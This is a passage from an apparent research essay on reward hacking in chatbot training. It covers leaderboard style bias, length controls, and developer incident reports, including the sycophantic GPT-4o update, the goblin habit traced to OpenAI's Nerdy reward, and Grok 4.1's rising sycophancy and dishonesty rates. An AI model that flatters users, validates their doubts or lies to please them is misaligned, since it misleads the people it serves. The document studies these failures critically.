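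But this calculation assumes the variants are identical, so the winner is only lucky. Real variants can differ in style, and if voters prefer one variant's style, new votes won't remove its advantage. If style alone made the true scores of 27 variants vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best would be about 20 points above the average, however many votes came in. Arena regards finding the best variant as a benefit of its leaderboard, and it may be one for a company that wants to please its users. Picking the best variant also selects for style, much like best-of-N applied to whole models.

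Training on Arena's data can also raise scores. Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a training set from 0% to 70%, and the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test drawn from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data. The gain could come partly from learning what Arena users ask and partly from learning the style they like, and the win rate doesn't distinguish the two.

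The choice of reward model also matters. *RM-Bench* (2024) compared reward models by how often they scored a concise correct answer above a long wrong one. Policies trained with the reward models that did better on this test gained more when AlpacaEval switched to the length-controlled score. A developer aiming for a high adjusted score would therefore have a reason to pick such a reward model, which would change the training reward. Whether the new reward model gave more credit to formatting would depend on how its developers had removed the length bias.

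Developers can also limit an exploit when they choose which model to release. *BiasReducer* collected Arena pairs in which voters chose the shorter answer with no extra formatting. Five public reward models agreed with the voters on only 20% to 51% of these pairs. A policy trained on the worst of these models would write long answers even where users didn't want them. A developer who checked the votes as well as the reward might notice this before release.

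### Length and formatting across releases

If the second optimizer had moved from length to formatting, answers should get shorter, or at least no longer, across successive releases while formatting increases. Researchers published length figures alongside AlpacaEval scores, which cover the length part of this prediction. The table shows these figures for some successive releases, taken from *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*.

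| Model | Words per answer | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 (baseline) | 324 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | 277 | 46.1% | 55.0% |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 282 | 51.3% | 57.5% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 296 | 14.7% | 13.9% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 302 | 33.2% | 34.4% |

Dubois and colleagues report that OpenAI's answers grew from an average of 1,140 characters for the June 2023 version of GPT-4 to 2,049 for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo. The answers then became somewhat shorter, and the raw win rate fell between the two versions of GPT-4 Turbo while the adjusted one rose. Llama's answers stayed about the same length from one generation to the next, although its win rate more than doubled.

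None of these figures distinguishes migration from unmasking. They cover the length of answers but not the number of lists, headers or bold phrases, so they don't show whether formatting rose when length fell. They also end in May 2024, three months before Arena introduced style control, so they don't show how developers responded to it. Chen and colleagues remark in their post that recent models seem more emotionally expressive than earlier ones, but they don't chart tone by release date.

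Arena's coefficients were nearly the same in August 2024 and April 2025. The coefficient on length went from 0.249 to 0.238, and the sum of the three formatting coefficients went from 0.074 to 0.063. These coefficients measure voters' tastes, not models' habits, and the later regression has more features. Still, they suggest that voters had not started to reward formatting more, so any rise in formatting over those months would need another explanation.

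LMSYS published its votes together with counts of style features, so researchers could plot formatting against release date for many models. They would need to compare answers to the same kinds of prompts, because a shift towards coding questions would change both length and layout. They would also need to know when each developer adopted a length control, in training or in choosing releases. Then they could check whether formatting rose faster after that date than it did over the same months at developers that hadn't adopted one.

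## Incidents in released assistants

Developers sometimes explain in public why a released assistant picked up a bad habit. These accounts are valuable because only developers can see the rewards used to train a commercial model. But they are limited as evidence of cause, because they usually involve several changes made at once and no unchanged model for comparison. To document migration from one exploit to another, an account would have to describe a control on length or style, a later rise in another exploit, and a reason to think the control caused it. No public account from 2025 or 2026 appears to cover all three, though several cover some of them.

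### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The update flattered users, and OpenAI says it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company recognized a problem by Sunday, April 27. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

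OpenAI first blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The blogger Willison called this explanation "relatively thin" and welcomed the longer account OpenAI published on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). According to the second account, OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on several reward signals at once, covering correctness, helpfulness, safety, whether users like the answers, and agreement with the Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave.

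The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the flattery when combined, and that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

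A new signal can have this effect even if the old one stays the same. As a hypothetical example, suppose the starting model agrees with a mistaken user half the time. The primary signal scores a correction 1 point above agreement, and the thumbs signal scores agreement 2 points above a correction. If the primary signal is the whole reward, the optimal policy at β = 1 agrees 27% of the time. If the primary signal gets 60% of the weight and the thumbs signal 40%, agreement scores 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points higher than a correction, and the policy agrees 55% of the time.

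The results of OpenAI's tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and no launch test measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style than about sycophancy. In a small A/B test, which compared the reactions of users given the new version with those of other users, people seemed to like the new version. OpenAI launched it based on that result.

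The A/B test's metrics included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the update had added to the reward. A policy that had learned to flatter people for a thumbs-up would therefore tend to do well in the test too, a weakness that OpenAI doesn't spell out. OpenAI has since promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, let behavioural faults block a launch even when A/B results look good, and try an optional early-testing phase. It also said it would give long-term satisfaction more weight in the feedback it uses.

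### Did flattery replace an earlier exploit?

OpenAI corrected GPT-4o's style shortly before the flattery appeared. Its *Model Release Notes* for January 29, 2025, describe the model as more enthusiastic with emojis, and the March 27 notes describe a new version as slightly more concise, with less nested formatting and fewer emojis. The flattering update came four weeks later. This is the order we would expect if exploits migrate after style is controlled. A push for brevity could plausibly favour agreement, since the endorsing answers in Lamparth and colleagues' Reddit data were shorter.

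The rollback counts against this reading. The notes list no GPT-4o update between March 27 and April 25, so OpenAI presumably restored the more concise March version, whose responses it called more balanced. The March changes therefore didn't produce the flattery on their own. They might still have made the model more prone to flattery once OpenAI added the thumbs signal, but neither account tests this. OpenAI also doesn't say how it made the March version more concise. If it did so through the system prompt, the training reward may not have changed.

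Both accounts fit the simpler explanation that a new reward signal brought its own bias and diluted the signal that had been restraining it. OpenAI says user feedback can favour agreeable answers, just as many reward models do, and it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the update. The episode resembles the earlier example in which a reward for length held confidence down until the researchers removed it. However, OpenAI weakened its main measure of a good answer, and it wasn't trying to correct an exploit.

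### Goblins and the Nerdy personality

OpenAI traced another fault to a particular reward much more precisely. Its *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigates why its models kept putting goblins and gremlins into metaphors. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, OpenAI found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The habit grew more noticeable with GPT-5.4. It was concentrated among people who had chosen "Nerdy", an optional personality with a playful system prompt. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere.

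OpenAI then compared answers the model had written to the same task during reinforcement learning, with and without the creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. Comparing answers to the same task avoids the pooling error of the fitted length curve, but it doesn't fully separate the effect of the word from that of the playful writing around it. Replacing "goblin" with an ordinary noun and rescoring the answer would separate them.

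OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt, but mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in answers written without that prompt. The company thinks the style transferred during training, and that later fine-tuning on the model's own answers could reinforce it. It found many creature words in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. A style fault that appears after a length control may therefore come from a reward that the developer has already dropped.

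OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had, but it had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the increase doesn't show that the fix failed. OpenAI added an instruction against goblins to the prompt of Codex, its coding assistant, as a stopgap.

OpenAI doesn't report that any new habit replaced the overuse of "goblin". Its search found that the model also overused "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", but these habits probably developed alongside the goblin habit, since the same investigation found them all. If OpenAI had filtered only "goblin" and noticed the raccoons one release later, it would have looked as if one habit had replaced the other.

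### Grok 4.1 and training against sycophancy

xAI trained Grok 4.1 heavily on style while trying to suppress sycophancy. xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025) describes reinforcement learning for style, personality, helpfulness and alignment, with reasoning models as the reward models. In blind comparisons on live traffic, people preferred Grok 4.1 to the previous version 64.78% of the time.

xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) compares it with Grok 4 on two faults. The sycophancy test counts how often the model accepts a wrong answer that the user suggests. The dishonesty test, MASK, gives the model a reason to lie and checks its reply against what it says when it has no such reason.

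| | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1, reasoning first | Grok 4.1, answering directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate | 7% | 19% | 23% |
| Dishonesty rate | 43% | 49% | 46% |

Both faults increased, although xAI trained the model against each of them and reports that this training worked. The style training may have pushed sycophancy above 23% before the training against it brought the rate partway back down. xAI doesn't give the rate without that training, so outsiders can't check this. It also ran the tests with its production system prompt, which could explain some of the change.

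The Decoder suggested that sycophancy may have risen along with empathy. Pressure to sound warm could well have that effect, but xAI doesn't name a cause or mention a length control. One of its sample answers, to a user grieving for a cat, is about twice as long as the previous model's and assures the user that the cat had a good life, which the user hadn't said. A single example chosen by the developer is weak evidence, but this one doesn't suggest that warmth had replaced length.

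### A word limit that hurt coding

Anthropic has reported that a length control harmed Claude Code, its coding assistant. Claude Opus 4.7 was wordier than its predecessor, so the company added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt to write at most 25 words between tool calls, the steps in which the model runs a command or edits a file, and at most 100 words in the final answer unless the task needed more. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that weeks of internal testing found no problem. Anthropic released the limit with the model on April 16, 2026, and users complained that the assistant had got worse.

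Anthropic then removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the limit on April 20. Of these accounts, this comes closest to a matched comparison, and it suggests overcorrection. Anthropic says Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it smarter on hard problems. The narrower tests failed to detect the damage, much like the multiple-choice benchmark in Lamparth and colleagues' runs with a length penalty.

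A prompt doesn't retrain the model, however, so no optimizer was pushing it toward another source of reward. The case shows that shortening answers can make them worse, but not how a policy would respond to a length penalty in training. The limit may also have lowered quality for reasons unrelated to length. Willison reports that members of the Claude Code team think lists of prohibitions in a prompt can lower the quality of the latest models' work.

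The complaints had other causes too. Anthropic had lowered the assistant's default reasoning effort on March 4, and from March 26 a bug made it discard its earlier reasoning. The changes affected different users at different times, and together they looked like a broad decline. An outsider who blamed the decline on the word limit would have been mostly wrong, since the complaints began before the limit existed.

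### Corrections in the release notes

OpenAI's release notes record many smaller style changes. The table lists those most relevant to length, layout and tone.

| Date | Model | Change |
|---|---|---|
| January 29, 2025 | GPT-4o | More emojis |
| March 27, 2025 | GPT-4o | Slightly more concise, less nested formatting, fewer emojis |
| April 25, 2025 | GPT-4o | More proactive in conversation; OpenAI withdrew the update for flattery |
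| June 6, 2025 | o4-mini | OpenAI withdrew a change to answer length after a rise in content flags |
| January 22, 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More conversational |
| February 10, 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More measured and grounded tone |
| March 3, 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer caveats, less overly declarative phrasing |
| March 16, 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer teasers, such as "You'll never believe…" |
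| May 28, 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | Fewer overly long or bullet-heavy answers |

The o4-mini entry is the nearest example of a length control followed by a new fault. OpenAI released a version of the model to improve the length of its answers, then withdrew it less than a week later because automated monitoring had flagged more content. OpenAI doesn't explain what was flagged, or whether the answers had become longer or shorter. If they were longer, there may just have been more text to flag.

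The order of the two March 2026 entries doesn't establish that the model began using teasers to tempt users to ask for more after it lost its caveats. OpenAI says only that the second update reduced the teasers, which may have been just as common before the first. The first update cut both caveats and declarative phrasing. A length control that removes hedges would be expected to make the wording more confident, so OpenAI seems to have been adjusting caveats and declarative phrasing separately.

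The last entry fits poorly with the idea that exploits shift from length to other features. Fourteen months after OpenAI made GPT-4o more concise and less heavily formatted, it was again correcting long, bullet-heavy answers, this time in a newer model. These habits either survived the earlier correction or returned with new training. As of OpenAI's update of August 18, 2026, the notes listed no further style change, which could mean that no new fault had followed or that none seemed worth an entry.

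OpenAI didn't obviously lose votes by correcting its model's style. Willison noted that the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had advertised as using fewer emojis, took second place on the Arena leaderboard. This fits Arena's finding that voters don't reward emojis in themselves.

### What developers leave out

None of these companies published a comparison run without the suspected change. OpenAI could have retrained GPT-4o without the thumbs signal, then without the memory changes, and measured sycophancy each time. It may have done so privately. Its public explanation of the flattery relies on how the signals are supposed to work and gives no measured rates. The evidence on goblins is stronger because OpenAI compared the reward's scores directly, but it still doesn't include a training run without the Nerdy reward.

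OpenAI says that each major GPT-4o update involved new post-training and often combined many small adjustments that it had tested separately, and the public sees only the combined result.

Developers also choose what to disclose. OpenAI did not announce the April update because it expected the changes to be subtle, and it later admitted that it had disclosed too little in its release notes. It is unclear from these accounts whether the training reward included a length penalty. For Llama 4 Maverick, outsiders could at least examine the experimental version's style because LMArena released its battles.

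The public hears about the incidents that users notice. People complained about flattery and goblins because both are obvious in a single conversation. Few users would notice a rise in stated confidence as small as the one in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment, and a developer who wasn't measuring confidence wouldn't know to report it.
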